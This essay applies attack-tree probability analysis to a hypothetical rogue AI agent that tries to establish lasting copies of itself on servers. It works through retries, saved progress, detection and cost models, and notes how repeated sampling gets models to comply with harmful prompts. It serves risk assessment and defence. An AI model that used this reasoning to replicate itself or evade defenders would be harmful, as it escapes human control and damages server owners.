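# Static attack trees and repeated attempts by many copies of an AI agent

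## What an attack tree calculates

An attack tree is a diagram that splits an attacker's goal into the steps that lead to it. The goal is the root, at the top, and branches run down through subgoals to single actions at the leaves. Security engineers draw attack trees to list the ways into a system and, once they have assigned a number to every leaf, to estimate how much a successful attack would cost or how probable it is. In most published trees the attacker is a person or an organised group. The arithmetic would be the same for a rogue agent, meaning an AI agent acting outside the control of any person or organisation. How the result bears on the risk from such an agent is less obvious and depends on assumptions that the diagram does not show.

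### Goal, steps and paths

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) introduces the idea with a physical safe. The root is the goal of opening the safe, and it has four subgoals: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it is easy to open later. The root is an OR node because any one of the four is enough. Eavesdropping on the combination, further down the tree, is an AND node because the thief must both listen in on a conversation and get the owner to say the combination during it.

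The leaves are the steps, actions that the analyst does not split further. A path is a set of steps that together reach the goal, where the attack fails if any one of them is left out. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga call this a minimal attack in *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* and illustrate it with the theft of a PIN. The thief either steals the notebook that contains the PIN, or intercepts transactions and breaks their weak encryption. Doing all three also works, but it is not a path, because stealing the notebook is enough.

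Attack trees derive from fault trees, which reliability engineers use to trace a machine's breakdown back to failures of its parts. A fault tree has no attacker who tries to make the parts fail and tries again when they don't. Weiss adapted the idea to security in 1991 with his threat logic trees, using the example of an intruder gaining administrator privileges on a UNIX system. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, 2013) counts threat logic trees as the first graphical technique for modelling attacks. It credits the name "attack trees" to *Toward a Secure System Engineering Methodology* (Salter, Saydjari and colleagues, 1998), but the name already appears in the abstract of a patent that Schneier applied for in December 1996.

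Schneier's 1999 article popularised attack trees but did not formally define what a tree means, and Mantel and Probst (2019) recall that researchers criticised this ambiguity. Mauw and Oostdijk supplied a definition in *Foundations of Attack Trees* (2005). They define a tree's meaning as the collection of attacks it allows, where each attack is a bag of steps. Two trees with different branches therefore mean the same thing if they yield the same collection. Mauw and Oostdijk deliberately left out the order of steps in time and any causal links between them. If a step occurs twice in a bag, the attack requires it twice, as when there are two doors to force; the repetition does not represent a second try after a failed first one.

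### The two rules

Suppose that every step has a probability of success and that the steps are independent, so that the outcome of one does not change the odds of another. At an AND node the attacker needs everything, and the probabilities multiply:

P(AND) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

At an OR node the attacker fails only if every option fails. The analyst therefore multiplies the failure probabilities and subtracts the product from one:

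P(OR) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The calculation starts at the leaves and works upward. *Predicting Cyber Attack Probability using Probabilistic Attack Trees* (Bryant, 2025) gives the example of an imaginary military drone. To send it a false navigation message, the attacker must control a device on the drone's internal data bus (probability 0.01) and get the message through (probability 0.45). Multiplying the two gives a probability of 0.0045.

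Multiplying probabilities at an AND node does not require the steps to be independent. Most attacks proceed one step after another, and the product is correct if each number is the probability that a step works once the earlier ones have worked. Similarly, at an OR node, the second number should be the probability that the second option works after the first has failed. If whatever defeats the first option also tends to defeat the second, the formula for independent options gives too high a total.

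### The server example

In this invented example, a rogue agent wants to set up a lasting copy of itself, meaning another running instance of the same model, on one server where it has none. It first needs access, either through a flaw in the server's software or with a stolen credential such as a password. Then it has to start the model there and make it survive a restart. The four input numbers for the arithmetic are also made up and don't describe any real server or model.

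| Node | Type | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit a software flaw | step | 0.10 |
| Use a stolen credential | step | 0.05 |
| Gain access | OR of flaw and credential | 0.145 |
| Start the model | step | 0.5 |
| Make it survive a restart | step | 0.4 |
| Lasting copy on the server | root: AND of access, start and restart | 0.029 |

Access fails with probability 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855, so it succeeds with probability 0.145. Multiplying this by 0.5 and 0.4 gives a probability of 0.029 at the root, or about one in 34.

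The tree has two paths. The path through the software flaw has probability 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.02, and the path through the credential has probability 0.01. Some analysts would report 0.02 for the whole tree, because a common metric, which Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues also use, takes the most likely single path. It multiplies probabilities at AND nodes and keeps the larger one at OR nodes. The 0.02 applies to an attacker who picks the best path and stays on it. The 0.029, which Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues call the total attack probability, applies to an attacker who will use either way in. The probability of getting in is the same whether the agent always tries both or tries the credential only after the flaw fails, since 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 is also 0.145.

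The result depends on how the analyst draws the tree. Suppose the two complete paths sit side by side under a single OR node, each with its own leaves for starting the model and for the restart. The OR rule then gives 1 − 0.98 × 0.99, or 0.0298. This is only slightly too high, but the error grows quickly as access becomes more likely. If the flaw and the credential each worked nine times out of ten, the correct root would be 0.198, while the side-by-side drawing would give about 0.33. The error comes from treating two appearances of the same step as two separate chances, which in effect adds an unintended retry. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues trace such errors to the leaf-to-root procedure, which cannot account for different branches relying on the same step. They also prove that many calculations on trees with shared steps are NP-hard. This means that no known method stays fast on every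 such tree as the trees grow, though a tree with four leaves is small enough for this not to matter.

### What 0.029 means

The root value is the probability that one attacker ends up with a lasting copy on one server, if it tries each step once and the defender does not react. The value is also conditional on an attack taking place. Bryant says explicitly that he calculates how likely an attack in his trees is to work once an adversary has chosen it, and that he leaves intelligence experts to estimate how likely that choice is.

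Spelled out, the assumptions are these:

- There is one attempt, meaning one run from the start until it succeeds or fails, and one target.
- Each step gets one try. The agent may turn from the flaw to the credential, since those are different steps, but if the model does not start, the attempt is over.
- The steps are independent, or the analyst has already adjusted the numbers for the ways in which they are not.
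- The probabilities stay fixed, so nothing that happens during the attack changes them. Schneier himself warns that node values change over time, as attacks become easier and as analysts get better information, so any one calculation is a snapshot.
- The defender does not respond. A plain attack tree has no place for a defender's moves. Wideł, Audinot and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond 2014*, describe an extension, the attack–defence tree, which adds countermeasures and the attacker's answers to them, but the analyst has to write all of these in.
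- The tree is complete. Schneier's advice is to hand it to someone else for additions, repeatedly and perhaps over several months, and he concedes that an attack may still be missing.
- The numbers fit this attacker. Bribery belongs in a tree for organised crime and can usually stay out of one for bored graduate students, to use Schneier's own contrast.

The 0.029 is a probability per attempt. Converting it to a risk per month or per year also requires the number of attempts in that period, N, which the tree does not contain.

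### Two senses of "dynamic"

The term "dynamic attack tree" often means only that some steps have a fixed order, so a tree with that label may still have several of these limits. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues call a tree dynamic if it contains a sequential AND, a node whose children must succeed from left to right. In one of their examples, a pickpocket who relies on luck succeeds only if he is already walking next to the victim when a car crash happens nearby. Kordy and colleagues instead divide methods into static and sequential ones, and their sequential class covers variation over time as well as order.

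Attack trees arguably included order from the beginning. Wideł and colleagues point to one of Schneier's own trees, in which an ordinary AND node joins getting access to a hard drive and reading a file on it, although the attacker can't read the file before getting access. Making the order explicit improves some results, such as the shortest time an attack can take. If two steps can run in parallel, that is the time of the longer step, but if they must run in sequence, it is the sum of both times. Explicit order doesn't change the probability in the server example, because access, start and restart already follow one another and the product of their probabilities is 0.029 with or without a sequential node.

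For the purpose of repeated attempts, a model is static if its probabilities do not depend on what the attacker has already tried or on what has happened since. A tree with sequential nodes and one fixed number per leaf is static in this sense, even if it is labelled dynamic. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues allow a leaf to hold a curve instead of a number, giving the probability that the step has succeeded by a certain time. An analyst could work repeated tries into such a curve, but the tree still could not represent a defender who changes the odds halfway through in response to a failed try. That requires a model that tracks the state of the attack, such as a Markov model.

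### What static trees do well

The static tree is still useful, first as a list of routes, which can by itself correct a wrong idea of where a system is weak. Schneier's tree for the e-mail encryption program PGP shows many ways to read an encrypted message without breaking the cryptography, such as recording the victim's keystrokes or capturing the screen. People worried about the length of the encryption key, but by his analysis that was probably the least important thing.

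A tree also lets the analyst estimate the effect of a defence before adopting it. In the safe example, the cheapest attack without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. Schneier supposes that the owner pays this person more, which raises the cost of the bribe fourfold, to $80,000. The cost of the cheapest attack only triples, to $60,000, because another route (presumably hired thugs) is now cheaper than the bribe.

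In the server example, starting the model and surviving the restart are steps on both paths. Halving the probability of either one halves the root probability, to 0.0145. Halving the probability of the software flaw lowers it only to 0.0195, and closing the flaw altogether still leaves 0.01, because the credential remains. Bryant recommends doing this systematically, varying one leaf at a time and recording how much the root probability changes. He uses the results to decide which part of a system to harden first.

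An attack tree also needs little data. The server example takes only four numbers, although Bryant thinks finding the leaf probabilities may be the hardest part of the procedure. One of his own estimates shows how rough they can be. A study found 83 confirmed cases of insiders leaking information from the US defence sector between 1985 and 2017, from which he derives a chance of about one in a million that any given person is such an insider. He raises this to one in 100,000 in case nine out of ten are never caught, then multiplies by 200 operators and enters 0.002 at the leaf. That number combines 200 chances for the attacker, one for each operator. A static tree can therefore represent many chances, provided the analyst knows how many there are before the attack begins.

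*How hard can it be?* (Nicoletti, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues, 2024) builds trees automatically from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that security experts have observed in real attacks. The catalogue shows how often attackers used a technique for a given purpose, but the paper acknowledges that it contains no success rates. These frequencies help to rank attacks by how likely a defender is to meet them, but they could not replace the 0.10 in the server example, which is the chance that a step works when someone tries it.

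A rogue agent with many copies makes nearly all the assumptions behind the 0.029 less plausible. It can try again after a failure and work on many servers at once, and what one copy learns may help the next. But a weakness shared by all the copies, or a defender who has noticed one of them, can make many attempts fail together. The figure may therefore be quite accurate for a single attempt but a poor guide to the chance that at least one attempt succeeds.

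## Retrying a whole path and retrying a single step

An analyst can treat N independent attempts as N identical options under an OR node. One attempt in the server example fails with probability 1 − 0.029, or 0.971, so all N fail with probability 0.971 to the power N. For any success probability p, the OR rule then gives:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

### Starting again from the beginning

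With p = 0.029, ten attempts give 25.5%. It takes 24 attempts to pass 50%, while 100 give 94.7% and 102 pass 95%. A success rate of one in 34 does not make success nearly certain after 34 attempts; the chance is then about 63%. To find how many attempts a given chance of success requires, solve the formula for N and round up:

N = ln(1 − target) / ln(1 − p)

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same calculation to find how many complete answers a language model must generate before at least one is probably right.

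When Np is well below one, the chance of at least one success is roughly Np, because (1 − p)^N expands to 1 − Np plus terms in p² and higher powers that hardly matter. For three attempts on the server, this approximation gives 8.7%, against a true value of 8.5%. For ten it gives 29% instead of 25.5%, and for 100 it gives 2.9, which can't be a probability. The approximation is never too low, even if the attempts depend on one another.

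Np is also the average number of successes if the attacker continues after the first one, which is the relevant quantity when every success does further damage. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates the expected yearly damage from several types of cyber attack, and it keeps the number of attempts per attacker per year separate from the probability that an attempt succeeds. For a rogue agent that needs only one lasting copy, the first success matters far more than the tenth, so the full formula is the better measure.

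N has to count the same kind of attempt that p describes. Murray and colleagues sometimes set the success of an attacker's preparations to 100%, because an attacker who fails at that stage never launches the attack, and their model accounts for this with a lower number of attempts. In the server example, an analyst might similarly count only the attempts that got past access. Then p would be 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and the original 100 attempts would become about 14.5. Using N = 100 with p = 0.2 would make success look practically certain.

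The formula holds for tasks that researchers can easily repeat. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) analysed repeated attempts by language models to solve 128 mathematics problems, and repeated attempts to make models comply with 159 harmful prompts. For each problem or prompt, the chance that every attempt had failed shrank exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. I don't think this is a hard test of the formula, though.

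Each attempt was a fresh sample from the same model, and no defender changed anything between attempts. The average over all problems improved much more slowly, because a few very hard ones stayed unsolved.

Repeated attempts also change the worst case. Nicoletti and colleagues call the probability of the likeliest single path, 0.02 in the server example, conservative because it assumes an attacker who knows the whole tree. But an agent that knows only about the software flaw and makes ten attempts through it succeeds with probability 0.183, so the figure is conservative only if the attacker stops after one attempt.

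Lohn (2025) concludes in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that if attackers can launch more attacks in the same time, defenders must make each attack less likely to succeed to keep the rate of intrusions the same. If an attacker makes ten attempts instead of one, the server's owner would have to cut p from 2.9% to about 0.29%.

### Keeping what has already worked

So far we have assumed that a failure at any stage sends the agent back to the beginning. If the model does not start, for example, the agent has to gain access again. Often the agent would still have access and could just try again to start the model. We call this saved progress, meaning that the agent does not have to repeat steps it has already completed.

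Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a two-part task in which a model solves each part with probability 0.5. A complete run solves both parts with probability 0.25, so at least one of two complete runs succeeds with probability 1 − 0.75², or 0.4375. If the model instead gets two separate tries at each part, it solves each part with probability 0.75 and both with probability 0.5625. The gap of 0.125 is the probability that one run solves only the first part and the other only the second, so that both parts are solved but neither run succeeds.

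In the server example the gap is much wider. Treat access as one stage, so that one try at it covers the flaw and, if that fails, the credential. Ten attempts from the start give 25.5%. With saved progress and up to ten tries at each of the three stages, the chance is

(1 − 0.855^10) × (1 − 0.5^10) × (1 − 0.6^10) = 0.791 × 0.999 × 0.994 = 0.786

or 78.6%.

Ten attempts from the start and ten tries at each stage do not take equal effort. With restarts, the agent makes ten tries at access but reaches the second stage only when access has worked, which on average happens little more than once. With saved progress, it can make up to ten tries at each stage, though it rarely needs them all. If the agent stops once it completes the path, it makes 10.7 tries on average with restarts and 9.0 with saved progress. A fairer comparison allows exactly ten tries in total, across all stages. The chance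 of success is then 18.6% with restarts and 55.4% with saved progress.

The same contrast appears in the average number of tries until success, if the agent never gives up. Call this average E for a single step that works with probability p. The agent always makes one try, and with probability 1 − p it is back where it was, so E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p. With saved progress the three stages simply add up:

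1/0.145 + 1/0.5 + 1/0.4 = 11.4

If the agent has to start the path over after every failure, it needs 1/0.029 = 34.5 attempts on average. Every attempt includes a try at access. The agent gets far enough to try starting the model in a fraction 0.145 of attempts, and far enough to try surviving the restart in a fraction 0.0725. That makes an average of 1.2175 tries per attempt and 42.0 tries in total.

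| Stage | Average tries with restarts | Average tries with saved progress |
|---|---|---|
| Gain access | 34.5 | 6.9 |
| Start the model | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Make it survive a restart | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Total | 42.0 | 11.4 |

The last stage takes the same number of tries either way. Nearly all the extra effort goes into gaining access again and again.

This matters for layered defences, one aim of which, according to Lohn, is to put up enough barriers that an attacker will not get through all of them in one go. Suppose the server's owner adds a fourth barrier that the agent passes half the time. The average number of tries rises from 42.0 to 86.0 with restarts, but only from 11.4 to 13.4 with saved progress, because the new barrier then adds just two tries.

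The difference grows with the length of the task. In a hypothetical case from Liu and colleagues, a task has 100 steps, and each try at a step has a 50% chance of passing that step's check. With up to 12 tries per step and very few false passes, the chance of completing the whole task correctly is over 95%. This limit allows 1,200 tries in total, but the average number used is below 200. Without saved progress, an attempt must pass all 100 steps in a row, and the chance of that is less than one in 10^30.

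In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied a related idea to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three pegs. Their system asked a language model for one move at a time, repeating each question until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. It solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes just over a million moves, without an error. The researchers calculated that the expected cost grows exponentially with the number of moves handled in one block, but only slightly faster than the length of the task when each block is a single move. The task was quite different from attacking a server, because the prompt contained the strategy and nobody was trying to stop the model. But an attacking agent can usually see whether a program has started, whereas this system needed votes because it had no direct way to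 check a move.

An agent may also believe that it has gained access when it has entered a decoy. Liu and colleagues show that more tries make it more likely that some result passes the check, but do not reduce the share of passed results that are wrong. If 5% of apparent successes at each stage of the server example were false and the agent never noticed, the 78.6% would fall to 67.4%. Even unlimited tries could not raise it above 85.7%.

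### Three kinds of step

Whether an agent keeps its earlier progress after a failed step depends on the position the failure leaves it in, and this can differ from step to step on the same path.

An agent can retry some steps without losing its earlier progress. Starting the model is probably one of them, because if the program crashes while loading, the agent still has its access and can launch it again.

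Other steps can be retried only by repeating the whole path. If the model does not come back after the server restarts, the agent may have nothing left on the machine and have to break in again. Suppose that only a failure at this last step sends the agent back to the beginning, and that it keeps its access if the model fails to start. On average, each round then takes 6.9 + 2 tries to reach the last step and one more to attempt it, and the agent needs 2.5 rounds. The total is 24.7 tries, about midway between the two earlier figures.

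Some steps cannot be repeated because failure closes the route. A credential may stop working after one suspicious login, or an employee who sees through a deception may warn everyone else. Lohn mentions another case, in which a failed attack reveals a previously unknown vulnerability to the defenders. The chance of completing the whole path cannot exceed the chance of passing such a step in one try. If the agent had only one try at access but ten at each later stage, its chance of success would be 14.4%, and more tries at the later stages could not raise it above 14.5%.

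Murray and colleagues model a stricter version of this with a CHOICE node, which they use alongside AND and OR. Any one of several techniques under the node would be enough, but the attacker can try only one. If access to the server were a CHOICE node, the agent would have to pick between the flaw and the credential, and its best chance of reaching the root would be 0.02 instead of 0.029.

The defender partly decides whether a step is repeatable. Guessing a password is repeatable on a system that accepts unlimited guesses. A temporary lockout after several wrong guesses, which Lohn gives as an example of a deliberate delay, makes the step slower but still repeatable. A permanent lockout closes the route.

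### Leaves that cover a whole year

A supporter of static trees could reply that none of this requires a different model, because the analyst only has to redefine the leaves. Each leaf would hold the chance that a step succeeds at least once this year, rather than the chance that it works when the agent tries it.

In some cases this is exactly right. Suppose the agent has ten tries at each step during the year. The leaf for the flaw rises from 0.10 to 0.651, the credential from 0.05 to 0.401, the start from 0.5 to 0.999 and the restart from 0.4 to 0.994. The ordinary OR and AND rules then give 0.791 for access and 0.786 at the root, the same 78.6% as before. This works only if the tries are independent, progress is saved, there is no detection, and each step has its own ten tries, however many the others have used.

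Kumar, Guck and Stoelinga (2015), in *Time Dependent Analysis with Dynamic Counter Measure Trees*, build such leaves for continuous time. They convert a step's probability of success p over a period t to a rate, λ = −ln(1 − p)/t. The chance of success by a later time T is then 1 − e^(−λT) = 1 − (1 − p)^(T/t), which is the formula for repeated attempts with T/t in place of N. They conclude that an attacker with enough time always succeeds. This follows from their choice of an exponential curve, which cannot represent a step that blocks the route once it fails.

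Murray and colleagues make a similar simplification within a single attack. They ask experts for one joint probability that covers all of an attacker's moves from one machine to another, even though an attack may require several. They accept that this simpler question loses some accuracy, because an attacker who has found one way to move may reuse it and do better on later moves.

The reply already fails if progress is not saved between attempts. When each leaf covers the whole year, the tree counts a success if every step worked at some point, even in different attempts. It therefore gives a 78.6% chance of success, while ten attempts from the start give 25.5%. This is easy to fix by keeping the original tree and applying the formula for N attempts to its root.

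A shared budget of tries is harder to handle. If the agent can make only ten tries in the whole year, each try at access means one fewer for the later stages. The correct probability of success is then 55.4%, but the tree gives 78.6% if each leaf's probability is calculated with all ten tries. Time can also be a shared budget, but in the model of Kumar and colleagues, an AND node does not make one step wait for another to succeed, so every step gets the full period. *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* has the equivalent problem with money.

 

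In that 2023 paper, the attacker pays for every step it tries, whether or not the step succeeds. An attacker who tries steps one at a time and reallocates the remaining money appears only as a possible extension. An analyst could lower the leaf values until the root came to 55.4%, but would first have to calculate that figure another way.

The OR rule overstates the chance of success when attempts share a risk of detection. Suppose that each failed try has a 10% chance of alerting the defender, who then ends the campaign, and that the agent can keep trying until then. If it uses only the flaw, its chance of getting in before detection is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10), or 52.6%. If it uses only the credential, the chance is 34.5%. The OR rule combines these into 69.0%, but the flaw can fail for good only if the defender has noticed the agent, and by then the credential is useless too. The true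 figure is 52.6% if the agent keeps to the flaw, and 45.7% if it alternates between the two, starting with the flaw. The analyst could correct the tree by setting the credential's chance of working after the flaw has failed for good to zero. That value is right only for an agent that never switches, and a leaf with one fixed number cannot represent an agent that decides as it goes along.

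## What limits the number of attempts

The formula for repeated attempts takes the number of attempts, N, as given, and so do risk models such as that of Murray and colleagues. But N depends on the attacker, which has to decide after each failure whether another attempt is worth the resources and may eventually run out of them.

### When another attempt pays

Buldas, Laud and colleagues, in *Rational Choice of Security Measures via Multi-Parameter Attack Trees*, model an attack as a gamble. The attacker pays for the preparation, then succeeds with probability p and collects the gain. Whether or not it succeeds, it may also have to pay a penalty. The expected payoff is

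payoff = −cost + p × (gain − π₁) − (1 − p) × π₀

where π₁ is the average penalty after a success and π₀ the average penalty after a failure. Both averages allow for the chance that nobody catches the attacker. The attack pays if p times the gain exceeds the cost plus the expected penalties.

In their worked example, an attack costs $14,000 to prepare and has a 0.1 probability of earning $150,000. Penalties average $2,000 after a success and $1,000 after a failure. The expected payoff is −$100, so a rational attacker would not attempt it. If preparation cost 1% less, the expected payoff would be positive.

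Buldas and colleagues use the rule for a single decision, whether to attack. If the attacker applies it again after each failure, and the probability, gain and cost have not changed, the next attempt is worth exactly as much as the last one. The attacker therefore either never starts or never gives up before it succeeds. Suppose that each attempt on the server costs $20 and there are no penalties. The agent needs 34.5 attempts on average, so N is zero if a lasting copy is worth less than about $690. If it is worth more, the agent stops only when it succeeds or runs out of money. A budget of $200 pays for ten attempts and gives a 25.5% chance of success, while $2,000 pays for 100 attempts and gives a 94.7% chance.

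Saved progress lowers the gain needed to make an attack worthwhile. If every try costs the same, an agent that starts over after each failure needs a gain greater than the cost of 42 tries, while one that keeps its progress needs only more than the cost of 11.4. Once the agent has gained access and can't lose it, the remaining stages take only 4.5 tries on average. Money already spent doesn't affect whether continuing is worthwhile, so an agent that wouldn't start the attack for a gain equal to the cost of ten tries should still finish it if it already has access.

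Unlike in this simple case, a real attacker may stop because it runs out of targets, its costs rise, a second success would be worth less than the first, or it concludes from a long run of failures that p is lower than it thought.

Buldas and colleagues express all of an attacker's gains in money, and they concede that terrorism fits badly into this scheme. A rogue agent might fit badly too, since it's hard to say what a lasting copy would be worth to it. But if its computing power is limited, it still has to choose which server to attack, and the rule can rank those options without a price in dollars.

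### What becomes cheaper for copies

In *Failure got cheap*, the blogger lucavauda cites cost figures for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. About 1,000 runs found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD for less than $20,000 in total, or at most about $20 a run. Lucavauda concludes that the number of attempts used to be a technical constraint and is now a budget item.

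According to lucavauda, the exploit buyer Crowdfense offers up to $7 million for a complete chain of exploits against Apple's iOS. If a run searching for such a chain also cost only $20, which seems unlikely, a 1 in 350,000 chance of earning the full $7 million would be enough to break even on average.

The OpenBSD runs only searched for a flaw, and the $20 covers only the computing. An attack on somebody else's server has other costs, and automating the work does not reduce all of them.

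Labour costs probably fall the most. A criminal group has to recruit, train and pay people, while a new copy of an agent starts with everything the model can do. Preparation costs also fall if copies can share the results, because the agent has to write an exploit or compile a list of servers only once. In a formula that lucavauda quotes from Carlini and colleagues (2025), the value of an exploit is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and writing the exploit. Since the formula subtracts that cost only once, an attack on thousands of small targets can be profitable even if attacking any one of them alone would not be.

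Running two copies of an agent takes twice as much computing power as running one, and a rogue agent has to buy or steal that power. It also has to buy or steal access to rented servers and accounts, which providers can close. Suitable targets are limited too, because a server needs enough memory and processing power to run the model. Extra copies don't increase the number of targets if they all find the same servers.

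Exposure also limits the number of attempts. A person who is caught might face a fine or prison, while a copy might lose an account or the machine it runs on. Suppose each failed attempt on the server carries a 10% risk of losing a $500 account, and the agent can continue from another account. The expected penalty is then about $49 per attempt, more than twice the $20 for computing, and the lasting copy has to be worth about $2,360 instead of $690 to justify an attempt. If computing became 90% cheaper, that threshold would fall only to about $1,740, whereas without the risk to the account it would fall from $690 to $69.

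### Skipping steps and stopping early

The cost of an attempt also depends on how many steps the attacker tries before the result is clear. In what Jürgenson and Willemson, in *Serial Model for Attack Tree Computations*, call the parallel model, the attacker launches all steps at the same time and pays for every one. Their serial model lets the attacker go through the steps in an order that it chose beforehand. It skips a step if neither success nor failure there could still affect the goal, and it stops as soon as it has reached the goal or can no longer reach it. The expected payoff is

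payoff = p × gain − sum over all steps of (chance of trying the step × its expenses)

In the parallel model, the chance of trying each step is simply 1.

One example is a four-step attack on a company's secrets. The attacker takes the steps in numerical order and needs step 2, step 4 and at least one of steps 1 and 3 to work. It has to try step 2 whether or not step 1 works, and the attack is over if step 2 fails. If steps 1 and 2 both work, the attacker can skip step 3 and needs only step 4. If step 1 fails and step 2 works, it needs both step 3 and step 4, and it gives up if step 3 fails.

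In an invented example, each step works half the time and costs 5, and a successful attack gains the attacker 100. The attack succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1875, so the expected gain before costs is 18.75. In the parallel model, the attacker pays 20 for all four steps and expects to lose 1.25. In the serial model, it tries an average of 2.625 steps, which cost 13.1, and expects to make 5.6. If it begins with steps 2 and 4, it tries an average of 1.875 steps and expects to make 9.4. The probability of success is the same in all three cases, but a rational attacker would launch the attack only in the serial model.

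In one of two theorems about this, Jürgenson and Willemson prove that the payoff for a given order depends only on which combinations of steps reach the goal. The analyst can therefore rearrange the branches freely, as Mauw and Oostdijk's definition requires. In the server example, the analyst could draw the two complete paths side by side without harm, as long as they mark the two leaves for starting the model as the same step, and likewise the two for the restart.

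The other theorem is that, for the same set of two or more steps, any order gives the attacker at least the payoff of the parallel model, and a strictly higher payoff if every step costs something. The probability of success can't change, because the attacker skips only steps that no longer matter. Its expenses can't rise, because it pays only for the steps it tries. Jürgenson and Willemson show that expenses fall when every step costs something by considering the last step in the order. If the earlier results sometimes settle the outcome, the attacker sometimes saves the cost of the last step. If they never do, the goal must depend on the last step alone, so the attacker skips all the others.

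Using fewer tries per attempt can also raise N. In the server example, suppose the agent can make 100 tries in total, and count the flaw and the credential as separate tries. If it tries all four steps every time, it can make 25 attempts, with a 52% chance of at least one success. If it skips steps it no longer needs and stops once an attempt can't succeed, an attempt takes 2.1 tries on average. It can then make about 47 attempts, and the chance rises to roughly 75%. The tree's success probability is 0.029 per attempt in both cases.

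In the serial model, the attacker never tries the same step twice. The attacker also cannot change the order of steps in response to earlier results, though Jürgenson and Willemson considered this more realistic but too complicated to analyse. A failure never puts the attacker out of action in the model, although they point out that in practice the attacker might be jailed.

Even finding the best fixed order is difficult. Jürgenson and Willemson warn in *On Fast and Approximate Attack Tree Computations* that computing time may grow faster than exponentially with the number of steps. Four steps have 24 possible orders, and 30 steps have more than 10^32. This is more of a problem for the analyst than for the attacker, who gains from any order as long as the attacker skips steps and stops early.

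### Costs that change with repetition

The analysis so far has assumed that every attempt costs the same. In *The Cost of Repetition*, Fruböse and Hetzel (2026) replace the fixed cost of a step with a function C(n), the total cost of carrying it out n times, and fixed damage with a function D(n). At an AND node, the cost functions add up, just as fixed costs do. Fruböse and Hetzel count executions, meaning complete runs of a path, and in their model every one succeeds.

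They borrow four shapes for the cost function from economics. The totals below follow from their formulas, with a starting cost of one unit for every shape except the superlinear one.

| Shape | How the cost behaves | Total for 1 | Total for 10 | Total for 100 | One of their examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First order | Same price every time | 1 | 10 | 100 | Breaking open cars |
| Zeroth order | One initial payment, then almost nothing | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | Self-replicating malware |
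| Sublinear | Unit price falls 20% with each doubling | 1 | 6.6 | 33 | Picking locks |
| Superlinear | Each execution costs more than the last | 0 | 450 | 495,000 | Getting past layered detection |

The superlinear formula comes from Brooks's law, the observation that the number of pairs who have to communicate grows much faster than team size. It equals zero for the first execution, so it makes sense only when combined with some other cost.

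For a rogue agent, an exploit that all copies share would have a fixed (zeroth-order) cost, while the cost of computing would grow in proportion to the number of attempts (first-order). The risk of getting caught could well grow faster than that, a possibility that Fruböse and Hetzel mention. Since a path usually combines several of these costs, the one that grows fastest eventually makes up most of the total. Even with a free exploit, the number of attempts is limited if each one uses up an account and accounts become harder to get.

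Damage can also change with repetition. It may level off once the attacker has hit the most valuable targets, or jump when a system with built-in redundancy finally fails.

Fruböse and Hetzel compare paths by the ratio D(n)/C(n), the average damage per unit of cost after n executions. They apply this ratio to an attack tree analysis of Germany's electronic patient record, which the research institute Fraunhofer SIT completed in October 2024, before the rollout. The analysis considered an outside attacker who wants to read a record without permission. It put the probability of success at 59% through the insured person's own access and 24% through a healthcare provider's computer system, so by these figures the insured person looks like the greater risk.

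Breaking into one person's access exposes one record, while breaking into a medical practice's access exposes the records of about 1,300 patients, if all of them use the system. Fruböse and Hetzel consider an attacker who steals a practice's access card and guesses the login data, each of which takes one unit of investment. From two units onward, the path through the practice has the better ratio.

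The original analysis contained no costs, so these are assumptions, and Fruböse and Hetzel don't claim to have calibrated them. But the ranking hardly depends on them. If the two percentages apply to single attempts, an attempt on a practice yields 312 records on average and an attempt on an insured person 0.59, so the attempt on a practice would have to cost over 500 times as much to lose its advantage. The path also determines N, since getting 1,300 records takes about four attempts through practices but about 2,200 through individuals. An attacker who wants one particular politician's record may still do better with the 59% path through individuals.

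### Changing paths along the way

The best path can also change as the number of executions grows. Fruböse and Hetzel compare two paths that do the same damage in an invented tree. An escalating path starts at half a unit but becomes more and more expensive, while a steady path costs 1.5 units to set up and one unit per execution. Three executions cost 0.7 units on the escalating path and 4.5 on the steady one. From the tenth execution on, the steady path has the lower total, and 20 executions cost 21.5 units on the steady path and 95.5 on the escalating one.

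An attacker can make more profit by switching paths than by staying on either one. Fruböse and Hetzel have it use the escalating path for six executions and then the steady one. A seventh execution on the escalating path would add 1.4 units of cost, whereas each execution on the steady path adds one unit once the setup is paid for. With the switch, twenty executions cost 18.25 units and do damage worth 26, for a profit of 7.8, compared with at most 4.5 on the steady path alone and 3.6 on the escalating path alone.

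This example also shows that the stopping rule can miss a profitable plan. Damage per execution declines at first, then jumps around the 17th, when the target's redundancy fails. An attacker that judged each execution only by its own return would stop after the fifth. To find the profitable plan, it has to compare whole campaigns. A rogue agent could face a similar threshold if, for example, it needed copies in several places before it could survive the loss of any one of them.

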